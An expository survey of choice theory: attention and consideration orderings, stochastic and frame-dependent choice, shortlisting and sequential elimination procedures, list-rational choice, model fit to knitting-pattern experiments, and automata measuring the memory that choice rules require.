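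With three options there are 6 × 6 = 36 combinations of O and P, but they induce only 19 different correspondences. In six of the combinations, O is the reverse of P, so the person thinks first of what she likes least. All six induce the correspondence C(A) = A, because she gets her worst option when n = 1, her second worst when n = 2, and so on. As with advertising, the correspondence then looks like total indifference, whatever her preference.

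If the observer records n, he can recover both orderings. Salant and Rubinstein consider pairs (A, n) in which n is at most the size of A, and prove that an extended choice function comes from some O and P if and only if it has three properties:

- **Attention 1.** If c({a, b}, 1) = a, then c(A, 1) ≠ b for every set A that contains a and b. An option that comes second to another in attention cannot be the first to come to mind when both are available.
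- **Attention 2.** If c({a, b}, 2) = a, then c(A, |A|) ≠ b for every set A that contains a and b. Someone who prefers a to b does not choose b after considering everything in a set that includes a.
- **Attention 3.** Suppose c(A, k) = a, and let x be an option that attracts less attention than every member y of A, meaning that c({x, y}, 1) = y. Then c(A ∪ {x}, k) = a. Adding x makes no difference if she still considers only k options.

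The rule clearly satisfies all three. For the converse, the observer builds O and P from choices between pairs. He puts a before b in O if c({a, b}, 1) = a, and in P if c({a, b}, 2) = a. Neither ordering can contain a cycle. If O had x before y, y before z and z before x, Attention 1 would rule out all three options as the choice from {x, y, z} with n = 1. Attention 2 rules out cycles in P in the same way, with n = 3.

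The remaining case is a set A with more than k members. Let B be the set of the first k members of A under O. By Attention 2, the choice from B with n = k is the best member of B under P. We then add the other members of A one at a time, in the order O. Each attracts less attention than everything already there, so by Attention 3 the choice stays the same. So the choice from A with n = k is the best of its first k members under P, as the rule requires.

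With ten options, the observer needs 90 choices, two from each of the 45 pairs, to predict the choice for all 5,120 combinations of a set and a number n. Clara takes pizza over curry when n = 1 but curry over pizza when n = 2, which shows that she thinks of pizza first but likes curry better. However, the observer has to know n, and a number that a person keeps in her head is harder to observe than a count of advertisements.

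### How often each option is chosen

Frequencies need a model of how the frames vary. Rubinstein and Salant suppose that a person always chooses in the same way from any given list, but that a random process determines the order. For example, a person looking for a camera may happen to visit any of several online shops, which stock the same cameras but list them differently. Let D be her choice function from lists and let μ be a probability distribution over orderings of all the options. The probability that she chooses a from A is

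μ({O : D chooses a when A is listed in the order O}).

The distribution μ does not depend on A, so changes in her choice probabilities from set to set come from D, not from changes in how often each order occurs.

By their theorem, D satisfies Partition Independence if and only if, for every μ, removing an option never lowers the probability of choosing any remaining option. Under Partition Independence, every order that makes her choose a from A also makes her choose a from any subset of A that contains a, so removing other options cannot lower the probability of a. For the converse, we need only consider distributions that give probability 1 to a single order. The condition then reduces to property α for that order, and we already know that property α for every order implies Partition Independence.

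The flat hunter, whose current favourite gets a bonus of 1.5, fails the test even if all orders are equally likely. From flats worth 0, 1 and 2, she takes flat 1 if she sees it first and flat 2 otherwise, so she gets the best flat with probability 2/3. If we remove flat 0, she keeps whichever of the other two she sees first, and the probability falls to 1/2. Removing the worst flat makes her less likely to get the best one, because starting with flat 0 always led her to flat 2.

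Someone who satisfies Partition Independence always passes, but her choice frequencies can still be misleading. Suppose an employer hires Adams 70% of the time and Baker 30% of the time when both apply. She may still consider them equally good. She could be hiring whoever she interviews first, if Adams goes first 70% of the time, or whoever she interviews last, if Adams goes first 30% of the time.

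Comparisons between pairs may also fail to predict choices from larger sets. Suppose a, b and c are tied, the first on the list wins, and the list is equally likely to be (a, b, c) or (c, b, a). Each option wins half the time against either of the others, but b is never chosen from all three because it never comes first. Rubinstein and Salant prove that no μ can produce such reversals if and only if D satisfies Partition Independence and no more than two options are ever tied.

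For satisficing, choice frequencies can show how often one option comes before another in the search, but not which of two satisfactory options is better. In *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice*, Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015) study a person who takes the first satisfactory option, or the best one available if none is satisfactory. This model fits any frequencies if the distribution of search orders can differ freely from set to set, so they assume that every option in a set has some chance of being searched first.

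The satisfactory options are then the ones that she sometimes chooses from every set that contains them. The observer can also recover her ranking of the unsatisfactory options, because she always takes the best of them when no satisfactory option is available. In one example, a and b are satisfactory and c is not, and a comes before b in three of the six search orders. Those three have probabilities 1/12, 1/6 and 1/8, so she chooses a with probability 3/8 and b with probability 5/8, even though she may value a more than b. Knowing which options she ever chooses from each set is enough to identify the satisfactory options and the ranking of the others. The frequencies add only the probability that a comes before b in the search.

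Frequencies can be much more informative if the observer knows how chance affects the choice. In *Stochastic Choice with Bounded Processing Capacity*, Marchant and Sen (2023) consider a person who can compare at most k options, where k is at least 2. From a larger set, she draws k options at random, with each group of k equally likely, and takes the best of them under a fixed strict preference. Her choice probabilities would be the same if she always examined the first k options on a randomly ordered list. Her choice probabilities from four options are as follows.

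| Options compared | Best | Second best | Third best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a set of m options with m > k, the probability of choosing an option that is better than i of the others is the number of ways to draw k − 1 options from those i, divided by the number of ways to draw k from m. The better of two options is therefore more likely to be chosen, unless both have probability zero. Exactly k − 1 options are never chosen, so counting them and adding one gives k. Marchant and Sen prove that her choice probabilities from all sets uniquely determine both k and the preference.

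Without the frequencies, her choices from a single set of four with k = 2 show only which option is worst. The collected choices also violate property α for correspondences. She sometimes takes the second-best option from all four, but never from a pair that contains the best, because she can compare both options in a pair. So no relation describes the collected choices, even though she uses the same preference every time.

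### Choosing which papers to read

People who cannot examine every option may not choose at random which ones to examine. Rubinstein and Salant asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine editing a law journal with room for one more article. Seven papers on different subjects, numbered arbitrarily from 1 to 7, had passed review, but the editor had time to read only three before deciding which to publish. The 131 students who answered chose papers to read with the following frequencies.

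| Paper | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students | 79% | 61% | 54% | 39% | 14% | 20% | 34% |

There are 35 ways to choose three papers from seven. If students had picked at random, about 3% would have chosen each combination. Instead, 39% chose papers 1, 2 and 3, and 19% chose papers 1, 4 and 7, the first, middle and last.

Rubinstein and Salant see a hint here that adding options can raise the probability of choosing an existing one. Suppose employers always list candidates alphabetically, interview three and hire the best of those, and the fifth candidate is the best of all. With seven candidates, 14% of employers who sample like the students would interview number 5 and hire her. If two more people apply whose names come last alphabetically, number 5 is in the middle of the list. If 19% of employers still interview the first, middle and last candidates,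 at least 19% now hire her.

The survey does not test this directly, since nobody chose from nine papers or picked one to publish. The gap between 14% and 19% is also small for a sample of 131. But the students' most popular answer also leads to violations. Suppose an employer interviews the first three candidates and hires the second, although the fourth, whom she does not interview, is better. If the first candidate withdraws, the fourth moves into the sample and gets the job, so the second candidate's chance of being hired falls from 1 to 0. Anyone who applies either of the two most common patterns to sets of different sizes will therefore violate Partition Independence for some rankings of the candidates.

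### Models that record the frame

Online shops and streaming services often keep exact records of what they showed a customer, so an analyst with access to those records can treat the frame as data. In the model in *Frame-dependent Random Utility*, the set X of available options stays the same and only the frame F changes. F is the set of options that carry a label, such as "recommended". A customer values x at u(x) without a label and at u(x) + v(x) with one, where v(x) ≥ 0, and chooses the option in X with the highest value, labelled or not.

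For a single customer, one axiom characterizes the model, Independence of Irrelevant Framed Alternatives, which requires that her choice stay the same when labels are removed from options she did not choose. It resembles property α, except that labels are removed instead of options. With three options, there are eight possible frames and 3⁸ = 6,561 ways to choose one option in each, but only 33 of these satisfy the axiom.

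Suppose a viewer values a drama at 6, a comedy at 4 and a western at 1, and a label adds 1 to the drama, 4 to the comedy and 3 to the western. With no labels she watches the drama. She switches to the comedy if it has a label, since 8 is more than 6 or 7, but a label never makes her choose the western. The analyst learns that the drama is best without labels, that a labelled comedy beats the drama whether or not the drama is labelled, and that a labelled western does not. He cannot learn whether she prefers the comedy to the western when neither has a label, because the drama is always available and beats both. If he had not recorded the labels, he would know only that she sometimes watches the drama and sometimes the comedy.

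Firms often have only the share of customers who chose each option. The random version of the model allows customers to have different u and v, and it fits the data if some mixture of these customers could produce the observed shares. Suppose 70% choose product a when nothing has a label, 45% when only b has one, 45% when only c has one, and 10% when both do. These shares contradict the model, even though it seems natural for a to lose customers as its rivals gain labels. A label on b alone draws 25% of all customers away from a, and so does a label on c alone. Anyone who leaves a when both have labels would also leave if only the product she switches to had one. So at most 50% of all customers can leave, which means at least 20% must still choose a.

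If ρ(a, F) is the share choosing a in frame F, the condition that fails is

ρ(a, ∅) − ρ(a, {b}) − ρ(a, {c}) + ρ(a, {b, c}) ≥ 0,

where the left-hand side is 0.70 − 0.45 − 0.45 + 0.10 = −0.10. There is a condition of this kind for every option a and every frame F. We take the shares of a in all frames that contain F, with a plus sign if the frame has an even number of additional labels and a minus sign if it has an odd number, and require the sum to be non-negative. If a has no label in F, the sum includes only frames in which a has no label. Choice shares for all frames fit the model if and only if they meet all these conditions.

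Even then, the data may not determine how many customers there are of each kind. Consider a market with only two products and these shares:

| Label on | a and b | a only | b only | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share choosing a | 40% | 70% | 10% | 60% |
| Share choosing b | 60% | 30% | 90% | 40% |

The 10% who choose a when only b has a label must choose a in every frame, and the 30% who choose b when only a has a label must always choose b. The other 60% choose the product with the label when only one has it, but they may differ when both products or neither has one. The share who choose a in both of those cases could be anything from 20% to 30%. If the four frames are equally common and nobody records them, the analyst sees only that 45% choose a, and cannot tell whether labels influence anyone.

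A more restrictive version of the model identifies more. It gives each option x a positive weight u(x), adds v(x) if the option has a label, and makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to its total weight. With at least three options, two axioms characterize this version. First, the ratio of two options' choice probabilities must stay the same as long as neither gains or loses a label. Second, an unlabelled option must not become less likely to be chosen when another option loses its label.

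The weights are then unique up to a common factor. The analyst can find them using only the frame with no labels and the frames with exactly one label, so ten products require 11 frames instead of all 1,024. Suppose a product's share rises from 20% to 50% when it alone has a label. If the weights without labels add up to 1, the product's weight is 0.2. With the label, its weight must equal the combined weight of the others, 0.8, so the label adds v = 0.6 and quadruples the product's weight.

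Recorded lists can help separate preference from attention. If 30% of customers choose the second of two products on a list, everyone may have looked at both and 30% preferred the second, or only half may have reached the second and 60% of those preferred it. Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Overload*, allow customers' preferences to differ and assume that the probability of reaching the next item is the probability of reaching the current one times a probability of continuing. They can reconstruct how often customers would choose each option if they looked at everything, given the order of the list and choices from enough different sets.

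The order also matters to whoever designs the list. In *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, Masatlioglu and Vu (2025) model customers who sometimes search the whole list for the best product and sometimes choose intuitively, which favours products near the top. They find that a self-interested platform may do best to put products that moderately benefit both itself and its customers at the top, instead of those it most wants to sell.

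Additional information recorded with a choice is not necessarily a frame. In *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026) use choice probabilities for every combination of a set of options and a set of attributes, such as a phone's screen size and camera. They recover how much attention each attribute receives and how the person ranks the options on it. But a customer has good reason to care about the camera, so if she changes her choice when the shop includes it in the comparison, that need not be a framing effect.

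## Procedures with several criteria or rounds of elimination

People often choose by more than one criterion. Some procedures with two criteria can still be described by a single ranking, but a small change in how the criteria are combined can determine whether such a description is possible.

### A threshold on one criterion or the other

Kalai and colleagues describe a person who wants to act as morally as possible without ending up too badly off herself. Let u(x) be the moral value of option x and v(x) its value to her. She picks the available option with the highest u if its v exceeds a threshold v*. Otherwise she picks the option with the highest v.

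Suppose an employee can give all of her bonus to charity, half of it or none, and v* = 1.

| Gift | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 0 |
| Half | 2 | 2 |
| None | 1 | 3 |

When she can give everything, half or nothing, the most moral option is to give everything, but its v is below the threshold, so she maximizes v instead and gives nothing. When she can give only half or nothing, the most moral option is to give half. Its v is 2, which meets the threshold, so she gives half. This violates property α, because giving nothing was her choice from the larger set and is still available in the smaller one.

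If the threshold is on u instead, she picks the option with the highest u when that u exceeds u* = 2.5, and otherwise picks the option with the highest v. Only giving everything passes the threshold, so she gives everything whenever she can. When she can't, she maximizes v by giving as little as possible. The ranking all ≻ none ≻ half reproduces these choices.

The same construction works for any u, v and u*, as long as there are no ties. It ranks the options with u above u* first, in order of u, and then the others in order of v. If any option passes the threshold on u, she chooses the one with the highest u, and removing other options doesn't change her choice. If none passes, none passes in any subset either, so she still chooses by v. But when the threshold is on v, an option she doesn't choose can make her switch criteria, as giving everything does in the first example.

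### Explaining choices with several rankings

Two rankings, by u and by v, explain every choice the employee makes under the first procedure. Kalai and colleagues generalize this method. A collection of strict rankings explains a choice function c if, for every set A, c(A) is the best option in A under at least one of the rankings. An explanation is more informative when it needs fewer rankings.

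With N options, N − 1 rankings can explain any choice function. Let b be any option not chosen from the full set. For each other option a, form a ranking with a first and b second. If the person chooses some a ≠ b from a set, the ranking headed by a explains it. If she chooses b, the set must be missing some option a, because she does not choose b from the full set. The ranking headed by a then explains her choice, since b is the best option available.

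Any choice function over N alternatives can be explained with N − 1 rankings, so such an explanation rules out no pattern of choice. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the share of choice functions that need fewer rankings tends to zero as N grows.

Some simple rules need many rankings. A person who always takes the second-best option needs log₂ N of them, rounded up, which is 10 for 1,000 options. Take McFadden's customer, who orders the second-cheapest wine, and suppose the list has bottles at $20, $25, $30 and $40. These two rankings explain all his choices:

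- $25 ≻ $20 ≻ $40 ≻ $30
- $30 ≻ $40 ≻ $20 ≻ $25

Neither is related to his reason for avoiding the cheapest bottle. The median voter is a more extreme case. With 10,000 candidates, his choices from sets of odd size need more than 9,400 rankings, although his rule can be stated in one sentence.

As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, the number of rankings is also a crude measure because it ignores whether there is any pattern in when each ranking applies. Two rankings explain the choices of Luce and Raiffa's diner, and the explanation is appealing partly because which one applies depends only on whether frog's legs are on the menu. But the method allows the ranking to vary from set to set without any pattern.

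### Shortlisting

A more disciplined procedure applies the same criteria, in the same order, to every set. Manzini and Mariotti study the two-criterion case in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (2007). The first criterion narrows the set to a shortlist, and the second picks one option from it. Each criterion is an asymmetric relation, which may leave pairs unranked. In each round, an option drops out if another remaining option beats it.

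Suppose a traveller first rules out any hotel if another available hotel has more stars and a lower price. She then chooses the remaining hotel nearest the beach.

| Hotel | Stars | Price | Distance from beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | $80 | 200 m |
| b | 4 | $100 | 500 m |
| c | 3 | $120 | 100 m |

Hotel b eliminates c, and the first criterion doesn't rank any other pair.

| Available | a, b, c | a, b | b, c | a, c |
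|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist | a, b | a, b | b | a, c |
| Choice | a | a | b | c |

In pairwise choice she takes a over b, b over c, and c over a, but she chooses a from all three. Rubinstein and Salant use this pattern to show that such a procedure can violate α. She never chooses hotel b when a is available, but adding b to a and c changes her choice from c to a because b removes c.

Manzini and Mariotti prove that a choice function comes from some pair of criteria if and only if it satisfies two axioms.

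- Expansion: if someone chooses x from S and from T, she chooses x from S ∪ T.
- Weak WARP: if she chooses x from {x, y} and also from a larger set T that contains y, she does not choose y from any set between the two, meaning any subset of T that contains both x and y.

Weak WARP allows the menu to affect choice within limits. Suppose a diner chooses steak over fish when these are the only dishes, and also when the menu adds a long list of pizzas. Weak WARP then rules out her choosing fish when the menu adds only some of those pizzas.

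Shortlisting satisfies Expansion because adding options can only make it harder to survive the first round. If she chooses x from S and from T, nothing in either set eliminates x in the first round. Any rival that reaches the shortlist from S ∪ T would also reach it from whichever of S and T contains it, where it failed to beat x. For Weak WARP, suppose she chooses x from {x, y} and from T. Then one of the criteria puts x above y, and nothing in T eliminates x in the first round. So in any subset of T that contains both x and y, x reaches the shortlist, and y loses to x in the first or second round.

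For the converse, Manzini and Mariotti construct the criteria from the choices. Let x eliminate y in the first round if she never chooses y when x is available, and let x beat y in the second round if she chooses x from {x, y}. Now let x be her choice from any set S. Nothing in S eliminates x in the first round, and any z in S that beats x in pairwise choice must drop out in that round. Otherwise, for every other member of S, she would choose z from some set containing that member. By Expansion, she would also choose z from the union of these sets, which contains all of S. Weak WARP would then stop her from choosing x from S, a contradiction. So x beats everything else on the shortlist in the second round.

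Rubinstein and Salant characterize a version of the procedure with a single axiom, exclusion consistency. Under this axiom, if adding b to a set changes the choice to something other than b, the person never chooses the originally chosen option from any set that contains b. The traveller picks c from {a, c} but a from {a, b, c}, so we can infer that b eliminates c, and she should never choose c when b is available. Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson (2022) point out in *On the number of non-isomorphic choices on four elements* that the two versions describe the same choice functions.

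Choices do not fully determine the criteria. Akgün and Gerasimou use the traveller's four choices as an example and list 12 pairs of criteria that reproduce them. We can count them by hand. No available option can eliminate the one she chooses in the first round, so the first criterion can contain only "a eliminates b" and "b eliminates c". It must contain "b eliminates c", because otherwise c would reach the shortlist from the full set and prevent her from choosing a, as it does from {a, c}.

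- If a does not eliminate b, the second criterion must put c above a and a above b. It can put b above c, put c above b or leave them unranked, which gives three possibilities.
- If a does eliminate b, the second criterion must put c above a, but it can treat each of the other two pairs in any of the three ways, which gives nine.

If we require both criteria to be transitive, the only remaining explanation is the traveller's actual procedure, in which b eliminates c and the second criterion is c ≻ a ≻ b.

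### More rounds and the role of cycles

Manzini and Mariotti also allow more than two rounds, with a fixed list of criteria applied one after another. They call a choice function sequentially rationalizable if some such list reproduces it. Many choice functions are not sequentially rationalizable, no matter how many rounds are allowed.

The reason is a property called Always Chosen: if an option beats every other member of a set in pairwise choice, the person chooses it from the set. Elimination in rounds has this property. Suppose x beats every other member of A in pairwise choice. For each other option y, the first criterion that ranks x and y must favour x, so y is eliminated before it can eliminate x. The person therefore chooses x from A.

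The employee who gives to charity and McFadden's customer both violate this property, so no number of elimination rounds reproduces their choices. When only two options are available, the employee chooses giving half over giving everything and over giving nothing, but when all three are available she gives nothing. The customer chooses the most expensive of three wines when it is offered with either one of the others alone, but not when all three are offered.

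A sequentially rationalizable choice function satisfies α if and only if its pairwise choices contain no cycles. Manzini and Mariotti prove this, and Apesteguia and Ballester (2009) state it in the presentation *Choice by sequential procedures*. If there are no cycles, the pairwise choices form a ranking, and the best member of any set is chosen over each of the others in pairs. By Always Chosen, the person chooses it from the whole set, so she maximizes that ranking. Conversely, no ranking can reproduce a cycle.

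Of the 24 choice functions on three options, six maximize a ranking and another six have a cycle in pairwise choice. Shortlisting can produce all 12 of these. The other 12 violate Always Chosen.

Manzini and Mariotti cite experiments in which cycles are common. In one by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 64% of subjects produced at least one cycle among three options, and between 14% and 29% of choices were cyclical. However, someone who picks at random from each of three pairs produces a cycle one time in four, so rates like these can't show on their own that people follow a rule that leads to cycles.

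One such rule chooses between payments at different dates. Suppose a person discounts future money by 10% a year. She first rejects any payment whose discounted value is more than $5 below that of another. She then takes the largest remaining payment.

| Payment | Discounted value |
|---|---|
| $100 now | $100.00 |
| $107 in one year | $96.30 |
| $115 in two years | $93.15 |

When all three options are available, she rejects the $115 and takes the $107. But when she chooses between $107 and $115, she takes the $115 because the discounted values are close. She also takes $107 over $100 and $100 over $115, so her pairwise choices form a cycle.

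If we postpone all the payments by ten years, the discounted values of the $100 and the $115 fall to $34.87 and $32.48. They are now within $5 of each other, so she takes the $115. Experimenters often observe this preference reversal, which occurs here even though her discount rate is constant.

### Successive comparison along a hidden list

The flat hunter goes through a hidden list, carrying the winner of each comparison forward to the next. Yildiz calls this procedure list-rational. It also satisfies Always Chosen, since an option that beats all the others wins every comparison it enters. But it can violate Expansion. Suppose a shopper considers phones 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order. She prefers 2 to 1, 1 to 3, 3 to both 2 and 4, and 4 to both 1 and 2. She chooses 4 from {1, 2, 4} and from {1, 3, 4}, but she chooses 3 when all four phones are available.

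| Available | Comparisons | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 2 beats 1, 4 beats 2 | 4 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 1 beats 3, 4 beats 1 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 beats 1, 3 beats 2, 3 beats 4 | 3 |

She chooses 4 from two sets but not from their union, so no shortlisting procedure with two criteria reproduces her choices. In *Choice by sequential procedures*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2013) use the same choices to show that procedures with more than two rounds can explain behaviour that two-round procedures cannot.

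In Yildiz's test, x must come after y in the list whenever adding y to some set violates path independence for x. The choices are list-rational if and only if these requirements contain no cycle.

The absence of a cycle is enough because we can then arrange the options in an order that respects all the conclusions. In any set, let x be the last option in that order. No other member has to come after x, so the prediction holds for each of them when we add x. She therefore keeps the winner from the set without x if it beats x, and otherwise chooses x, as successive comparison requires.

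For the employee's donations, the test finds a contradiction.

- She gives nothing when all three amounts are possible, although she prefers half to nothing in pairwise choice. So "none" must come after "half".
- She gives half when the alternative is everything, and also when it is nothing, but not when all three are possible. So "half" must come after "none".

### Game trees, status quo bias and routes

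Some choices result from a conflict between people or between one person's motives. Suppose Eva picks a restaurant and Finn then orders a dish for them to share. The Italian restaurant serves pizza and pasta, and the Thai restaurant serves noodles and curry. Finn prefers pizza to pasta and noodles to curry. Eva ranks the dishes pasta ≻ curry ≻ pizza ≻ noodles, and she knows what Finn will order.

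When all four dishes are available, Eva expects pizza at the Italian restaurant and noodles at the Thai one, so they eat pizza. If the noodles have sold out, Finn would order curry at the Thai restaurant. Eva prefers curry to pizza, so they eat curry even though pizza is still available, and their joint choices violate α.

Yildiz points out that shortlisting reproduces the outcomes of games like this. Finn's preferences eliminate pasta when there is pizza, and curry when there are noodles, and Eva's ranking then decides. But no list reproduces these outcomes, because when three options form a cycle, successive comparison always selects the last one considered. The couple choose curry from the cycle of pizza, pasta and curry, so curry must come after pizza in the list. They choose pizza from the cycle of pizza, noodles and curry, so pizza must also come after curry, which is impossible.

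Xu and Zhou generalized such games in 2007. In their model, each option is at the end of one branch of a tree, and at each fork someone with her own preferences chooses which way to go, anticipating later decisions. Successive comparison along a list is a special case. The first fork is a choice between the last option on the list and the winner among all the others, and each later fork repeats this with the options that remain.

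Apesteguia and Ballester compare these models with one of status quo bias, based on work by Masatlioglu and Ok. A person ranks the options. One of them, d, is her status quo, and only the options in a set Q are clearly better than d. If d is not available, she follows her ranking. If d is available, she keeps it unless something in Q is also available. In that case, she takes the best available option in Q under the stronger form of the bias, and the best available option other than d under the weaker form.

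Suppose an employee whose current health plan is d ranks three plans x ≻ q ≻ d. Plan q is better than d in every respect, while x is better than d overall but covers fewer doctors, so Q contains only q. She chooses x over q, q over d, and d over x. When all three are available, she chooses q if the bias is strong and x if it is weak.

Apesteguia and Ballester relate the models using a route, a fixed order of all pairs of options. A person finds the first pair on the route whose options are both in the set she faces, discards the one she likes less, and repeats this with the remaining options until one is left. If the route begins with {b, c}, the traveller choosing among the three hotels discards c and then b, which leaves a, her actual choice. If it begins with {a, b}, she ends up with c, and if it begins with {a, c}, she ends up with b.

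The more routes reproduce a person's choices, the closer she is to maximizing a ranking.

- If every route works, she maximizes a ranking.
- Status quo bias and game trees each require a whole family of routes to work. For game trees, the options fall into groups within groups, and the routes in question compare options within a group before comparing them with options outside it.
- Sequential rationalizability requires only one route to work, if none of the criteria contains a cycle.

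Each of these models is a special case of the next: choice by a single ranking, status quo bias, game trees, and sequential rationalizability. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that each model after the first explains some choices that the previous one does not. Their 2009 presentation also places a model between status quo bias and game trees, in which the chooser compares options successively along a list.

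For an example of the last step, suppose Eva and Finn eat curry when all four dishes are available, and their other choices stay the same. Their choices from three dishes still require a tree that separates the Italian dishes from the Thai ones, and with all four dishes this tree leads to pizza. But six rounds of elimination reproduce all their choices: pasta eliminates noodles, pizza eliminates pasta, noodles eliminate curry, pasta eliminates curry, curry eliminates pizza, and pizza eliminates noodles. With all four dishes, noodles drop out in the first round, so they can't eliminate curry in the third.

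### How well the models fit real choices

Akgün and Gerasimou tested shortlisting and two models of limited attention on the knitting experiments from the first section. The comparison covers the 82 dress participants and 167 poncho participants whose choices did not fit a single ranking. The dress participants chose from every set of two or more dresses, but the poncho participants faced no sets of three. Participants received a knitting pattern, and some also received yarn.

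In both attention models, the person has one ranking but considers only some of the available options, and chooses the best of those. In "choice with limited attention", by Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, removing an option she does not consider doesn't change which options she considers. In "overwhelming choice", by Lleras and the same three colleagues, if she considers an option in a set, she also considers it in every subset that contains it.

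To measure how permissive each model is, Akgün and Gerasimou simulated 10,000 people who chose at random in each experiment. The table shows the share of people whose choices each model fits perfectly.

| Model | Dresses, real | Dresses, random | Ponchos, real | Ponchos, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting | 4.9% | 1.2% | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| Overwhelming choice | 62.2% | 34.7% | 62.3% | 20.9% |
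| Limited attention | 91.5% | 36.9% | 100% | 100% |

The limited-attention model fits best, but for the ponchos it fits everyone's choices, including those of every random chooser. Akgün and Gerasimou attribute this to the lack of three-item sets, since the model can be made to fit by choosing suitable assumptions about attention in sets that nobody saw.

Which model does best depends on how we balance fit against permissiveness. If we take the share of real participants a model fits and subtract the share of random choosers it fits, limited attention does best for the dresses and overwhelming choice for the ponchos. If we divide the first share by the second instead, shortlisting with transitive criteria does best for both, though it fits few people. For the dresses, it fits real participants about six times as often as random choosers, but only 4 of the 82 participants. For the ponchos,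 it fits them 56 times as often, but only 15 of the 167.

Many of these people may have made a mistake. For 68% of the 82, changing a single choice is enough to make all their choices fit one ranking, and fewer than one in 40 random choosers come that close. For 80% of the 167, changing one or two choices is enough. If someone follows a ranking but once takes the second-best option, limited attention can explain the choice by assuming that she overlooked the best option in that set and considered every option in the other sets. Shortlisting cannot explain the mistake if the set has three or more options, because the mistake violates Always Chosen. So part of the difference in fit may reflect how the models treat errors rather than how people choose.

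A model that fits a person's choices perfectly can also explain them in many ways. The traveller's four choices have 11 explanations under limited attention and six under overwhelming choice, and each of the three hotels is her favourite in at least one of these explanations. For participants in the dress study whose choices fit limited attention, the average number of explanations is 1,932. Akgün and Gerasimou reduce this average to eight by discarding an explanation whenever another has the same ranking but assumes the person considers more options. By contrast, the ranking that comes closest to a person's choices is usually unique.

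### How rare such choices are

Giarlotta and colleagues counted how many choice functions on four options fit each model, treating two functions as the same if they differ only in the names of the options. This reduces the 20,736 possible choice functions to 864, each representing 24 of the originals.

| Model | Number out of 864 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking | 1 | 0.1% |
| Status quo bias | 6 | 0.7% |
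| Successive comparison along a list | 10 | 1.2% |
| Game trees with a ranking at every fork | 11 | 1.3% |
| Shortlisting | 11 | 1.3% |
| Sequential rationalizability | 15 | 1.7% |
| Overwhelming choice | 304 | 35.2% |
| Limited attention | 324 | 37.5% |

In *Bounded rationality is rare*, Giarlotta and colleagues prove that for most models of this kind, the share of choice functions that the model fits tends to zero as the number of options grows. The proof uses the fact that if a model fits someone's choices from all subsets of X, it also fits her choices from all subsets of any smaller set of options drawn from X. A model can therefore fit a choice function on many options only if it fits the choices within every group of four.

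With 13 options, for example, we can form 13 groups of four such that any two groups share exactly one option. No set of two or more options is then contained in two groups, so the 13 tests are independent for a random chooser. The share of choice functions that fit limited attention is therefore at most 0.375¹³, or about three in a million. For shortlisting, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 2 × 10⁻²⁵.

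These limits apply when we observe the choice from every set. With 13 options there are 8,178 sets of two or more, far more than any participant could face in an experiment.

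## Memory, complexity and order effects

Someone who chose at random would almost never produce choices that fit a ranking, yet many people's choices do fit one. A possible reason is that following a ranking takes little memory, because a person going through a list has to remember only the best option so far. Salant (2011) proves in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality* that maximizing a strict preference takes less memory than any other procedure that ignores order. Some procedures take even less, but their choices depend on the order of the list.

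### An automaton that reads a list

An automaton is a simple model of a computer that is always in one of a finite number of states. Salant uses one to represent a person who reads a list of options item by item. The state represents what she remembers of earlier items, such as which one was best. In this model, the same option may appear on a list more than once.

An automaton has four parts:

- a finite set of states;
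- an initial state q₀;
- a transition function g, where g(q, x) is what happens when the automaton reads option x in state q: it either moves to a state (possibly the same one) or stops;
- an output function f, where f(q, x) is the option it chooses if it stops at x in state q, or if x is the last item.

A choice function from lists picks one option from each list. Its state complexity is the smallest number of states an automaton needs to make the same choice from every list.

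The output depends on the current item as well as the state, so the person needs no memory to choose the item in front of her. She needs states only to store information about earlier items.

Suppose a satisficer faces four options, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and finds 3 and 4 satisfactory. She needs only one state. She stops at 3 or 4, continues after 1 or 2, and always outputs the current item. From the list (2, 1, 3, 4) she takes 3, and from (2, 1) she takes 1.

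Someone who maximizes the preference 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 needs three states. Each cell in the table gives her next step, followed by her choice if the list ends there.

| State | Reads 1 | Reads 2 | Reads 3 | Reads 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀: nothing better than 1 so far | stay, 1 | go to q₁, 2 | go to q₂, 3 | stop, 4 |
| q₁: best so far is 2 | stay, 2 | stay, 2 | go to q₂, 3 | stop, 4 |
| q₂: best so far is 3 | stay, 3 | stay, 3 | stay, 3 | stop, 4 |

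From the list (2, 1, 3, 1), she moves to q₁, stays there, moves to q₂, and chooses 3 when the list ends. She doesn't need a state for option 4, since she can stop as soon as she sees it. She doesn't need to remember option 1 either, since whatever comes next is at least as good.

The flat hunter, who gives her current favourite a bonus of 1.5, can manage with less memory than a maximizer. Suppose the flats are worth 0, 2, 3 and 4. She can forget the flat worth 0, because every better flat beats it despite its bonus. She can stop at the flat worth 3, because with its bonus even the best flat doesn't beat it. She has to remember only the flat worth 2, which with its bonus beats 3 but loses to 4, so two states are enough. Her choices depend on the order in which she sees the flats, since she takes 2 from (2, 3) but 3 from (3, 2).

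### Counting states

Salant shows that the procedures that need only one state are exactly the satisficing ones. An automaton must choose x from the list that contains only x, so if it has a single state, it outputs x whenever it stops at x or the list ends with x. Such automata can differ only in where they stop. If we call the options at which an automaton stops satisfactory, it chooses the first satisfactory option, or the last option if none is satisfactory.

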